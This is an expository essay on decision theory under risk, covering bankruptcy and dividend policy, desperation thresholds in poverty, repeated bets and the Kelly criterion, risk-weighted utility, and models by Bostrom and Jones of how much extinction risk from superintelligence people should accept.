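Dutta and Radner use the certainty that profit-maximising firms go bankrupt to challenge Milton Friedman's well-known argument that competition drives out firms that do not maximise profits. A firm that pays out a constant amount below its average earnings has some chance of surviving forever. If investors fund enough such firms, practically all the survivors will eventually be firms that did *not* maximise profits. *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale* (Radner, 1996) gives conditions under which profit maximisers that can change their size also go bankrupt for certain. Many bolder firms may have gone bankrupt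 long ago, so the cautious payouts of very old firms do not show that business owners in general are cautious. This selection may be slow, though, as the average of 75,000 periods in the last row of the table suggests.

The barrier policy is not always optimal. *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* notes that it is optimal when the reserve follows Brownian motion, and in the standard insurance model when claim sizes follow an exponential distribution. Azcue and Muler found an example with a different claim distribution in which another policy is better.

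### The desperation threshold

Poor households also have a level below which they must not fall. A tenant owes €1,000 in rent on Friday and will lose her home if she cannot pay. If she has €600, a sure gift of €200 still leaves her short, so she may prefer a one-in-five chance of €400, although it is worth only €80 on average. If she has €850, she takes the €200 because it covers the rent.

de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, call the critical level a *desperation threshold*. They use it to reconcile two common views of poverty: that poor people avoid risks because they cannot afford a loss, and that they take risks because they have little to lose. In their model, utility rises steeply around the threshold and is flatter on either side. Someone just above the threshold should avoid risks, and someone far enough below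 it should take them.

The idea comes from the biology of small birds, which need a certain amount of energy to survive a winter night. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* links this starvation threshold to ethnographic accounts of people in poverty, including Scott's description of a "danger zone" among South Asian farmers.

The tenant with €600 is risk-seeking by the usual definition in terms of money, because she prefers a gamble to a sure amount larger than the gamble's average payoff. De Courson and colleagues say that her taste for risk has not changed, and borrow the term "risk response" for what she does. The two descriptions are compatible. Her utility function over euros has a convex stretch, but only because of what euros can buy her this week. If the landlord cancelled the debt, that stretch would disappear, whereas someone who simply likes gambling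 would keep gambling.

#### Evidence from experiments and surveys

In laboratory games with an artificial threshold, such as a minimum score for receiving any payment, people usually take more risks below it and fewer above it. In an experiment reported in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, being below a threshold led participants to steal. But they could lose at most a small bonus, and they were mostly educated and well off.

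Results outside the laboratory are mixed. Most studies in rich countries find that poorer people take fewer risks in gambling tasks. In poor countries, some studies find the same, others find no link, and a few find the opposite. De Courson and colleagues point to a survey of Americans over 50 in which the poorest and richest fifths were the most willing to take risks. In the same survey, people who relied heavily on social security took more risks shortly before their payment arrived, when they were most likely to be short of money.

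De Courson and colleagues tested the model on 472 French and British adults, surveyed monthly for up to a year. Each month, participants chose seven times between a 50 percent chance of €800 and a sure amount, which ranged from €100 to €700. The researchers measured objective resources by comparing income with unavoidable costs, and subjective resources by asking people how likely they thought they were to become destitute or lose their home or job. They counted anyone who took more than four gambles as a risk taker and anyone who took none as a risk avoider.

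| Group | Risk takers | Risk avoiders |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 6% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% by objective resources | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Lowest 5% by subjective resources | 12% | 23.7% |

Both extremes were more common among people with the fewest resources, although the increase in risk takers was statistically significant only for the subjective measure. Answers also varied more among people with few resources, as the model predicts if some of them are just above their threshold and others below it.

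The model also predicts, more precisely, that risk taking first falls and then rises again as resources shrink. Only one of four preregistered analyses supported this. It used a subjective measure of resources and fitted two straight lines joined at a turning point, with fewer than 4 percent of responses below that point. People who were panicking for some other reason might also have described their finances more pessimistically and reported more willingness to gamble. The gambles were hypothetical, so nobody could use the €800 to pay the rent. The survey gives good evidence that poverty is associated with both extremes of risk taking, but only weak evidence that a threshold is the cause.

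#### Impatience from the same source

A threshold can also make someone look impatient. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) models a person whose resources change randomly over two periods. An extra euro is most valuable when it may lift her over the threshold. If she is close to the threshold today, she is less likely to be that close tomorrow, because her resources may rise or fall. She therefore wants the euro now, even though she does not discount the future. If she is somewhat further above the threshold, she can meet today's needs but might not meet tomorrow's, so she prefers to save.

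Below the threshold, her best choice depends on whether she can recover from falling short. If it means a bad month she can recover from, she should accept the shortfall today and save her resources for tomorrow. If it means eviction, with no way back, she should put everything into today. A borrower who is only trying to avoid eviction may look extremely impatient when she takes out a payday loan at an annual interest rate of around 400 percent. In the French and British survey, people with the fewest resources were more than twice as likely as others to choose the immediate payment every time.

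### What an observer can infer

An observer can't infer an agent's attitude to risk from a bold choice alone. A person who stakes everything on a bet she has a 0.6 probability of winning may be risk-neutral over money and have no target, or she may need to double her money in one round. The observer also has to find out what the agent needs, how long it has, and who bears the loss if it fails.

An observer can learn more by changing the circumstances and seeing how the agent responds. Extra money makes the tenant with €600 more cautious if it brings her just above her threshold, but it makes the owner of a firm with a low reserve bolder. Someone with CARA utility and no target or threshold would not react to it. A longer deadline should make a gambler more cautious in a favourable game but not at roulette, where bold play is best however much time she has.

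De Courson and colleagues followed the same people as their finances changed. When people's income fell relative to their unavoidable costs, they usually took fewer risks, as expected of someone above a threshold. Only about half of the variation in risk taking came from lasting differences between people, and the rest came from the same people answering differently in different months, though some of that was probably noise.

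## Many bets in a row: whether a long run makes caution unnecessary

People rarely face only one gamble. Over forty years an engineer chooses employers, houses and investments, and any of these choices may turn out well or badly. A common argument concludes that caution is a mistake for anyone with a long future:

1. An agent with a long future will face many favourable gambles, mostly independent of one another.
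2. Over many gambles luck averages out, so the agent ends up with close to the expected amount per gamble.
3. An agent that accepts every favourable gamble will therefore almost certainly end up better off than one that refuses them.
4. An agent should judge each gamble as part of the whole series, so it should act as if it were risk-neutral.

Whether the second and third steps hold depends on how the gambles combine. Winnings may add up, as when someone bets $100 every week, or compound, as when she bets a share of whatever she has.

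### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson (1963) describes offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. He would gain $5,000 on average from a hundred bets, and would lose money overall only if he won fewer than 34 of them. The probability of that is about 1 in 2,300.

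Samuelson thought his colleague had misapplied the law of large numbers. The law is about the average result per bet, whose standard deviation falls from $150 for one bet to $15 for a hundred. But the colleague would win or lose the total, whose standard deviation rises to $1,500, and he could lose as much as $10,000.

Samuelson then proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series must also refuse the series. For 100 bets, those levels range from $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it. However the first 99 bets turn out, he would rather not take the hundredth, so 99 bets have a higher expected utility than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

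An agent with CARA utility can meet this condition, because its attitude to a fixed bet never changes with wealth. It refuses the bet if α is above about 0.0048 per dollar. At α = 0.005, one bet is worth −$1.65 to it, and it would pay $165 to avoid a series of a hundred, even though such a series almost always makes thousands of dollars. The second premise is true of the average, but it doesn't change this agent's choice.

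Few people can have such preferences. If someone with concave utility refuses Samuelson's bet at every wealth level, the value he places on an extra dollar must fall by at least half each time he becomes $300 richer. After gaining $3,000, he would value an extra dollar less than a thousandth as much as before.

Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying the theorem too broadly. If the single bet becomes acceptable at higher wealth, and losses remain bearable at lower wealth, a long series may be worth taking. Suppose each dollar below the colleague's present wealth matters 2.5 times as much to him as each dollar above it. One bet is then worth 100 − 125 = −25. Two bets give a quarter chance of winning $400, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200, so together they are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = +25. He refuses one bet and accepts two, without violating expected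 utility theory. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with the theory and "quite usual."

Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds the opposite for the utility functions economists use most. An agent with CRRA utility and ρ = 2 needs $401 in wealth to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven. With $430 it would take one bet but refuse two. Ross's result requires utility to grow without limit as wealth rises, and it requires a limit on how bad losses can be. CRRA utility with ρ above 1 meets neither condition.

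Whelan's thresholds may overstate how unattractive a long series of bets is. The threshold rises with the number of bets largely because the agent must be able to cover losing all of them. Eleven losses cost $1,100, and an agent with $1,103 accepts eleven bets even though it might end up with only $3. Someone with $100,000 in savings could easily cover a hundred losses.

The colleague's reason for accepting the series was that he was "virtually sure to come out ahead." Samuelson considers someone who always chooses whichever option is more likely to leave him better off. This person would accept a gamble with a 51 percent chance of winning a million dollars and a 49 percent chance of losing a million. His preferences could also be circular. Suppose one gamble offers a 51 percent chance of a small gain and otherwise a large loss, while a second offers a 51 percent chance of a small loss and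 otherwise a large gain. He would prefer the first gamble to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the second gamble. Yet he would prefer the second gamble to the first, because it turns out better about three times in four.

Samuelson thinks the colleague should have asked to *divide* the bet into a hundred tosses, each winning $2 or losing $1. He would then gain $50 on average and lose at most $100. Insurance works the same way. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss, but if it also doubles the number of its owners, each owner bears less risk.

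The long-run argument is stronger when a gamble can only add to what the agent has. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 percent chance of curing 101, which cures slightly more people on average. With square-root utility over the total number cured, an agent prefers to gamble every time only if it will face the choice more than about 2,540 times. With logarithmic utility (of the number cured plus one), the threshold is about 5,060. With CARA utility, an agent that would refuse a single gamble would also refuse a run of any length.

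Wilkinson also states a general theorem that an agent will always follow expected value over enough repetitions if its absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth. This is too strong. An agent whose utility function is the sum of two CARA functions, with α = 0.005 and α = 0.01, is a counterexample. Its absolute risk aversion strictly falls as it gets richer, but it refuses Samuelson's bet at every level of wealth. By Samuelson's proof, it therefore refuses any number of these bets.

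### Bets that compound

Suppose an agent plays 20 rounds of an even-money bet that it wins with probability 0.6, and it can stake any share of its wealth each round. It has no target to reach, so the reasons for bold or timid play do not apply.

A risk-neutral agent stakes everything in every round. Each round multiplies its expected wealth by 1.2, so after 20 rounds it is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times what the agent started with. But the agent keeps any money only if it wins all 20 rounds, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. The high average comes entirely from that rare case, in which the agent ends up with about a million times its original wealth.

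If the agent instead stakes a fixed share f each time, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. The logarithm of its wealth therefore changes by an average per round of

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. For any winning probability p above one half, the same calculation gives f = 2p − 1. This is the *Kelly stake*, after J. L. Kelly, who published it in 1956. In the median result, 12 wins and 8 losses, the agent's wealth grows by a factor of 1.2¹² × 0.8⁸, or about 1.5.

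| Share staked each round | Average wealth after 20 rounds | Median wealth | Chance of losing half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.49 | 1.35 | 2% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.19 | 1.50 | 13% |
| 40% | 4.66 | 0.95 | 40% |
| 100% | 38.3 | 0 | 99.996% |

Luck does average out here in the logarithm of wealth, which is a sum of independent changes, one for each round. By the law of large numbers, the average change per round settles near its expected value, but wealth itself need not. An agent that stakes everything on every favourable bet will almost certainly end up poorer than one that never bets, which is the reverse of the third premise.

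The Kelly stake is also the choice of an agent with logarithmic utility. For CRRA utility in general, the best share satisfies

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = 1.5^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 2, this gives a stake of about 10 percent, and at ρ = 0.5 about 38 percent. These stakes are the same however many rounds there are, so a longer run does not bring a cautious agent's stake any closer to a risk-neutral agent's. In the last round, the best stake is the same share of wealth however rich the agent is, so the value of entering that round is a constant times w^(1−ρ). In the round before, the agent faces the same problem with utility multiplied by a constant, which leaves the best stake unchanged, and so on back to the first round. With logarithmic utility, the constant is added instead, and the best stake is again unchanged.

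### The same share of wealth at every horizon

In 1969, Merton's *Lifetime Portfolio Selection Under Uncertainty* and Samuelson's companion paper, *Lifetime Portfolio Selection by Dynamic Stochastic Programming*, extended this reasoning to an investor who also decides how much to spend. She divides her savings between a safe asset and stocks. If she has CRRA utility and returns in different years are independent, the fraction of her wealth she should hold in stocks does not depend on how long she will invest or how much she discounts the future.

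In Merton's continuous-time version, that share is

(expected return on shares − safe return) / (ρ × variance of the return on shares).

If shares return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, she should put half her wealth in shares at ρ = 2 and a quarter at ρ = 4. A lower discount rate makes her spend her wealth more slowly but doesn't change how she divides it between shares and the safe asset.

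*Risk-Return Analysis, Volume 2* calls it a clear but counterintuitive result that investors should not become more cautious as they approach retirement. Financial advisers usually recommend the reverse. As The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* points out, Samuelson's assumptions do not always hold, and several ways of relaxing them make the horizon matter again:

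- The investor may have a salary. Suppose ρ = 2 and she wants half her total wealth in shares. At 30 she has $100,000 in savings and safe future pay worth $900,000, so she wants $500,000 in shares, five times her savings. At 60 the two amounts are reversed, and she wants only 56 percent of her savings in shares.
- She may be able to make up for losses by working longer or saving more. A young investor has more time to do this, so she can take more risk.
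- Returns may not be independent. If good years tend to follow bad ones, shares are less risky over long periods, and an investor with ρ above 1 should hold more of them. If she does not know the average return, a longer horizon adds risk, because the same mistaken estimate affects every year.
- Her attitude to risk may not be constant relative to wealth. With CARA utility over each year's consumption, she invests a fixed amount rather than a fixed share, and the amount is larger when she can spread a loss over more years. Someone who must stay above a minimum or reach a target by a deadline also has to take account of the time left.
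- She may be unable to choose the size of her risk. An engineer cannot stake a tenth of her career on founding a company, so how long she expects to earn a salary affects how much of her wealth the bid puts at stake.

For many people, future earnings or the ability to adjust may therefore justify the advice to take more risk when young, but a long series of independent returns would not be enough.

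### Whether faster growth is a reason to want logarithmic utility

The Kelly stake makes wealth grow faster in the long run than betting any other fixed share of it. Its supporters often treat this as a reason for everyone to bet as if they had logarithmic utility. Ekhad and Zeilberger list the assumptions behind Kelly's recommendation, including that money is infinitely divisible, the game never ends and the opponent has unlimited wealth. They credit Breiman with the underlying theory.

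Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, describe the guarantee as holding in the limit of infinite time: an agent that maximises its growth rate will eventually be richer than one that uses another strategy. But in the game with p = 0.6, after 20 rounds, an agent that stakes 20 percent has only a 60 percent chance of being ahead of one that stakes 10 percent. That chance takes about a thousand rounds to reach 95 percent, which is almost ninety years at one bet a month.

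Samuelson later objected that even a guarantee that is almost certain to hold would not show that the Kelly stake has the highest expected utility. An agent with ρ = 2 illustrates the gap. Its utility is −1/w, where w is its wealth, and at the Kelly stake each round multiplies the expected value of 1/w by

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1.

The agent's expected utility never changes, so it is indifferent between making Kelly bets forever and never betting. After 1,000 rounds, the median Kelly bettor's wealth has grown more than 500-million-fold, and the chance of having lost money is below one in a thousand. The agent is still indifferent because gains can raise its utility only up to a limit, while losses can lower it without limit.

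Anyone who finds this absurd has reason to doubt that ρ = 2 describes their preferences over such a huge range of wealth. That doubt is a judgment about the value of very large and very small fortunes, which facts about growth rates cannot settle. The growth result is a reason to use the Kelly stake for an agent that already wants, above all, to be almost certain of being richest in the distant future. For other agents, it only describes what someone with logarithmic utility would achieve.

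#### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters and others have revived the case for growth under the name *ergodicity economics*. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one agent equals its average across many agents at one moment. In a coin game that Peters uses, a player's money rises by 50 percent on heads and falls by 40 percent on tails. Players who start with $100 have about $13,000 on average after 100 tosses, but the median player has about 50 cents. The growth of the logarithm of money is ergodic in this game, but money itself is not.

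*In this particular battle between physicists and economists, I'm taking the economists' side* (2020), a blog post, quotes a press account of Peters's criticism, which says that under expected utility theory people should choose whatever maximises their wealth. That describes someone who is risk-neutral about money. Someone who maximises expected logarithmic utility refuses to play Peters's game with her whole fortune, because ln 1.5 + ln 0.6 is negative. The game therefore gives no reason to abandon expected utility theory.

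Price and Connaughton's version of the idea is harder to dismiss. They accept that maximising growth amounts to maximising expected utility with a particular utility function, but argue that expected utility theory does not explain which function an agent should have. In their account, the function depends on the type of gamble, and is linear when winnings add up and logarithmic when they compound. On this view, Samuelson's colleague should accept even a single bet, provided he can afford the losses, because winnings from such bets add up.

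Unlike ordinary expected utility theory, this predicts that the same person will change her attitude to risk when the experimenter changes how the bets combine. Price and Connaughton's simulations suggest that this would be hard to test. They gave artificial agents with different utility functions a long series of choices between a safe and a risky option. As the agents became richer, their choices generally became harder to tell apart. When gambles grow more slowly than wealth, they become small risks to a rich agent, so risk aversion makes little difference to what the agent chooses.

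The investment firm Elm Wealth reported an experiment in which participants, mostly students of economics and finance and young finance professionals, received $25 in real money and had thirty minutes to bet it on a coin that favoured heads. They could win up to $250, but learned of this limit only when they placed a bet that could reach it. Roughly 30 percent went bust. Staking a fixed 10 or 20 percent of their money each time would have left them almost no chance of going bust, so those who did were betting badly by either standard. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about which theory is right.

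### Risk aversion without curved utility

The risk-averse agents discussed so far all have concave utility functions. Some philosophers think that a person can dislike risk even if each extra unit of what she wants is worth as much to her as the last. Rethink Priorities gives the example of two diners who agree that one restaurant is more than twice as good as another and that they have a 50 percent chance of getting a table at the better one. One takes the chance, and the other goes to the worse restaurant, where a table is certain. They disagree about how much weight a bad outcome should get.

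Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* represents this disagreement with a separate function, r. Let u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on be the utilities of a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, and let pⱼ be the probability of doing at least as well as outcome j. The gamble's value is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak often uses r(p) = p², which gives unlikely improvements less weight. Since p² is the chance that two independent attempts both reach a given level, an agent with this function values a gamble at the average of the *worse* of two independent draws. In the reference example, this agent makes the bid when 3p² > 1, or when p is above 0.58. An agent with square-root utility has the same threshold, so an observer could not tell from this choice alone which kind of risk aversion an agent has.

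The theory can explain choices that expected utility theory cannot. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that no utility function over money is consistent with both preferences. An agent with r(p) = p² who values $5 million twice as much as $1 million has both. The agent values the first gamble at 0.99 times the certain million, because even a 1 percent chance of nothing lowers the gamble's value.

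#### Samuelson's colleague again

Risk-weighted utility can also justify the colleague's two answers. With r(p) = p² and utility linear in money, one bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25. Two are worth −$12.50 and three about +$9. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, n, but the deduction for risk grows only in proportion to √n, so n bets are worth roughly 50n − 85√n. A hundred are worth about $4,150. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) gives a slightly lower figure.

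Samuelson's proof does not apply to this agent, because one step of the proof fails for it. Once the agent knows the result of the first toss, it will refuse a second bet whether it has won or lost. But before the first toss, adding the second bet raises the value of the package from −$25 to −$12.50. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, shows that the case against the colleague depends on *event-wise dominance*, a principle that forbids this pattern. It says that if an agent would prefer not to add a bet after each possible result of the earlier ones, it must also prefer not to add it beforehand. Someone who cares about the spread of her total winnings has good reason to reject the principle, because the second bet may offset the first.

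Rejecting resolute choice exposes Buchak to Thoma's argument. Suppose Samuelson offers his bet once a day for a hundred days. A resolute agent plans at the start to take every bet and sticks to that plan. A sophisticated agent expects to refuse the last bet, so it treats each earlier one as if it stood alone and refuses them all. It gives up an almost certain gain, even though at the start it would have paid up to about $4,150 to force itself to accept every bet. Many defenders of theories like Buchak's therefore recommend resolute choice.

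But life is already a long series of risky choices. Thoma argues that a resolute agent should consider them together, since decision theorists commonly hold that a choice is rational only if the agent would make it after considering everything relevant. When the choices are taken together, the value per bet approaches the expected value as the series lengthens, and the agent becomes nearly risk-neutral about small stakes. Samuelson's colleague probably already had retirement savings in shares. If he had counted those risks, he might have accepted even the single bet.

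An agent could avoid this result by considering its choices in smaller groups. In Thoma's example, a commuter chooses each day between cycling, which always takes the same time, and a train that may be early or late. With the same utilities as in Samuelson's bet, she cycles if she plans two days at a time and takes the train if she plans three. Her attitude to risk is the same in both cases, so neither she nor anyone else could work out from it what she should do. Thoma concludes that the theory either recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility theory or gives very little guidance.

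Wilkinson replies that people do not live long enough for the two theories to agree about everything. Two gambles with the same average but different risks never become equally good under risk-weighted utility, however often the agent repeats the choice. For other gambles, the theories agree only after a very long series. With r(p) = p², an agent would need roughly 320,000 repetitions to prefer a 1 percent chance of curing 101 people to curing one person for certain. Wilkinson mistakenly says 11, and correcting the figure strengthens his case. Over 11 repetitions, the gambles are worth only about 1.1 cures to the agent, against 11 certain ones.

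Thoma's conclusion is also limited to small stakes, and many of the most important choices are large and rare. Suppose the engineer must choose between a salary worth $1 million over her career and a company with an even chance of bringing her $3 million or nothing. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, the company is worth $750,000 to her, so she keeps her job, which is worth $250,000 more. If she also planned to take 10,000 of Samuelson's bets, that difference would shrink only to about $246,000, because the bets' total payoff has a standard deviation of just $15,000, far too little to offset the failure of her company.

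## Staking a whole lifetime on a longer one

The engineer can look for another job if her company fails, but some failed bids leave nothing to go back to. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years, and a doctor offers her a treatment that will either kill her at once or let her live another 1,000. Her ordinary life is the secure stream, and no later gamble can make up for losing it. How large a risk of death should she accept?

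### The largest acceptable risk

Let U(T) be the value she puts on T more years of life, with U(0) = 0. Her threshold probability of survival is then U(40)/U(1000), so the largest risk of death she should accept is

1 − U(40)/U(1000).

If she is risk-neutral over years, U(T) is T, and she accepts any risk below 1 − 40/1000, or 96 percent. With square-root utility, the limit is 1 − √(40/1000), or 80 percent.

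Now suppose she is risk-neutral but discounts at 3 percent a year, purely from impatience. A life of T more years is worth (1 − e^(−0.03T))/0.03, which is 23.3 for 40 years and 33.3 for 1,000, so she accepts a risk of up to 30 percent. If she also takes the square root of the discounted total, she accepts at most 16 percent.

The answer depends heavily on how long she would live without the treatment:

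| Attitude | 10 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral over years | 99% | 96% | 94% |
| Square-root utility | 90% | 80% | 76% |
| 3% discounting | 74% | 30% | 17% |
| Both | 49% | 16% | 9% |

In the reference example, discounting cancelled out because the prize and the secure stream covered the same periods. Here the prize is the 960 years that a successful treatment adds after the first 40, while she would lose everything from today onward if it failed. At a 3 percent discount rate, those 960 years are worth only 10 years of life now, less than half of the 23.3 she would be staking.

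Risk aversion also reduces the value of these distant years, but because they come on top of the 40 she already expects. Since both attitudes reduce the value of the same years, the second has a smaller effect once the first is counted. The square root raises the chance of survival she requires from 4 to 20 percent without discounting, and from 70 to 84 percent with it.

An even longer life would tempt only some of these agents. An agent with square-root utility and no discounting would accept a 90 percent risk for the chance to live 4,000 years. An agent who discounts at 3 percent values even an endless life at 33.3 undiscounted years, so she would not accept more than a 30 percent risk for any extension.

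The acceptable risk also depends on whether she counts the years she has already lived. If she is 35 and applies the square root to her whole lifespan, death now leaves her with a total of 35 years instead of zero, and the acceptable risk rises from 80 to 90 percent. Past payoffs cushioned losses for the lifetime-total agent in the same way.

### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to everyone now alive. Here the treatment is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might cure ageing or kill us all. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

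The simplest version of the model assumes people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch lowers everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

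Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while research makes it safer. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, while about 2.5 percent of people die in that time. Delay stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, after 9.4 years. An early launch is better if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough.

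The first column of figures below follows from Bostrom's formulas, and the waiting times are from his tables. They all start from a 50 percent risk.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97% | 9.4 years | none |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
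| 3% discounting, life after launch twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | none |
| The same, with risk aversion | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting alone has a large effect. The 44 percent limit is still higher than the woman's 30 percent, mainly because people in Bostrom's model may die in any year, and a discounter values an uncertain 40 years less than a guaranteed 40.

The last two rows both assume that life after a launch is twice as good, so comparing them shows the effect of risk aversion. Risk aversion lengthens the wait by less than two years if safety improves quickly and by over four if it improves slowly.

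Discounting can favour launching sooner, as Bostrom points out. If life after the launch is ten times as good and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.1 years without discounting and 4.1 years at a discount rate of 3 percent. But discounting lowers the highest risk that people would accept if they had to launch now or never. In that case they compare the launch with an ordinary life. If they can wait, they compare it with a later launch, and the more impatient they are, the more they mind postponing the better life.

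The risk aversion in Bostrom's tables is mild, though he concludes that even substantial risk aversion leaves the overall picture much the same. He uses CRRA utility with ρ between 0.15 and 0.35, based on studies of how people value different lengths of life, and the table above uses 0.26. With square-root utility (ρ = 0.5), the limit of 61 percent would fall to 47 percent, and at ρ = 0.9 it would be 12 percent. With logarithmic utility over remaining years, nobody would accept any risk of immediate death.

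In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once a finished system exists for researchers to test. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor should usually want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

### What the analogy leaves out

The model covers only people alive today, and Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. This omission matters because the patient in the analogy risks only her own life. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish her own death from human extinction, since both end her life. But for someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself, births make up for individual deaths, and only extinction can end the family line.

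If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, a family that replaces its dead can expect to last about 1,000 years without superintelligence. Making each member live longer, with fewer births, adds almost nothing to that. Someone who values the family line in this way should accept very little risk of extinction, unless superintelligence would make life much better or reduce other threats to humanity.

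Jan Kulveit, commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that ordinary people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as the world not ending. Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the perspective as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also argues that some people's concern for their grandchildren, which favours delay, roughly balances other people's concern for their ageing parents.

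The surgery patient also decides for herself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom answers a similar complaint by saying that one can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the calculation alone cannot justify a launch. Bostrom says the same about policy in general, and also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

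According to a footnote in the paper, the probability of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Both leave an average of 42 years per person, slightly more than 40, so both are acceptable under the model. This is another gap in the model, because almost everyone would call the second plan mass murder and an average of years of life can't explain why.

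### Jones: higher consumption or longer lives

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. He finds that the answer depends very strongly on the curvature of utility over consumption. The gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction with logarithmic utility, but people should be far more cautious with CRRA utility and ρ of 2 or more.

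*At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes the logarithmic case. In it, AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of ending the world, and people use it for 40 years, by which time their consumption has grown about 50-fold.

A short calculation gives almost exactly these numbers. Suppose each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of losing everything, and people can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. They should continue for another year as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what they consume in it.

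Suppose a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, this multiple is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so people stop after 40 years, when they are about 55 times richer and have run a total risk of 33 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, they should stop at a multiple of 5, which is below today's 6, so they should never start.

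With ρ = 2, the multiple is 7c − 1, which rises much faster. It reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of about 4 percent. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, while extinction would take away a life that is now better.

At ρ = 2, utility in this example is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption from tomorrow on would make each year of life only a sixth better. That gain would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven, or 14 percent. Jones reports that his cautious results also hold in a "singularity", in which growth becomes explosive, if utility has such a ceiling.

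That ceiling doesn't limit the value of a longer life, because each extra year adds a whole year's utility. If AI doubled people's remaining 40 years and left their consumption unchanged, they should accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent without discounting and 23 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post that works through Jones's results, 10 percent growth and a doubled lifespan together justify a risk of about 30 percent, and replacing 10 percent growth with infinite growth barely changes that figure. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

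The people in Jones's model are risk-averse over consumption, but they value the second 40 years of life as highly as the first, apart from any discounting. Bostrom's risk-averse people also value each additional year less than the one before. If Jones's people had square-root utility over lifespan, doubling it would justify a risk of only 29 percent instead of 50, before discounting. So this model's strongest reason for accepting extinction risk depends on people not being risk-averse about how long they live.

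### How risk aversion can produce discounting

The examples so far treat impatience and risk aversion as separate attitudes, but Bommier has argued that risk aversion about the length of life can itself make people discount the future.

Take someone with no impatience at all, who has a constant chance m of dying each year and CARA utility over the number of years she lives. She is deciding whether to enjoy a small treat now or t years from now. Mortality alone discounts the later treat by a factor of e^(−mt). If she lives to enjoy it, she will already have had t more years of life, which makes any further good worth less to her by a factor of e^(−αt). She therefore gives the later treat a weight of

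e^(−mt) × e^(−αt) = e^(−(m + α)t).

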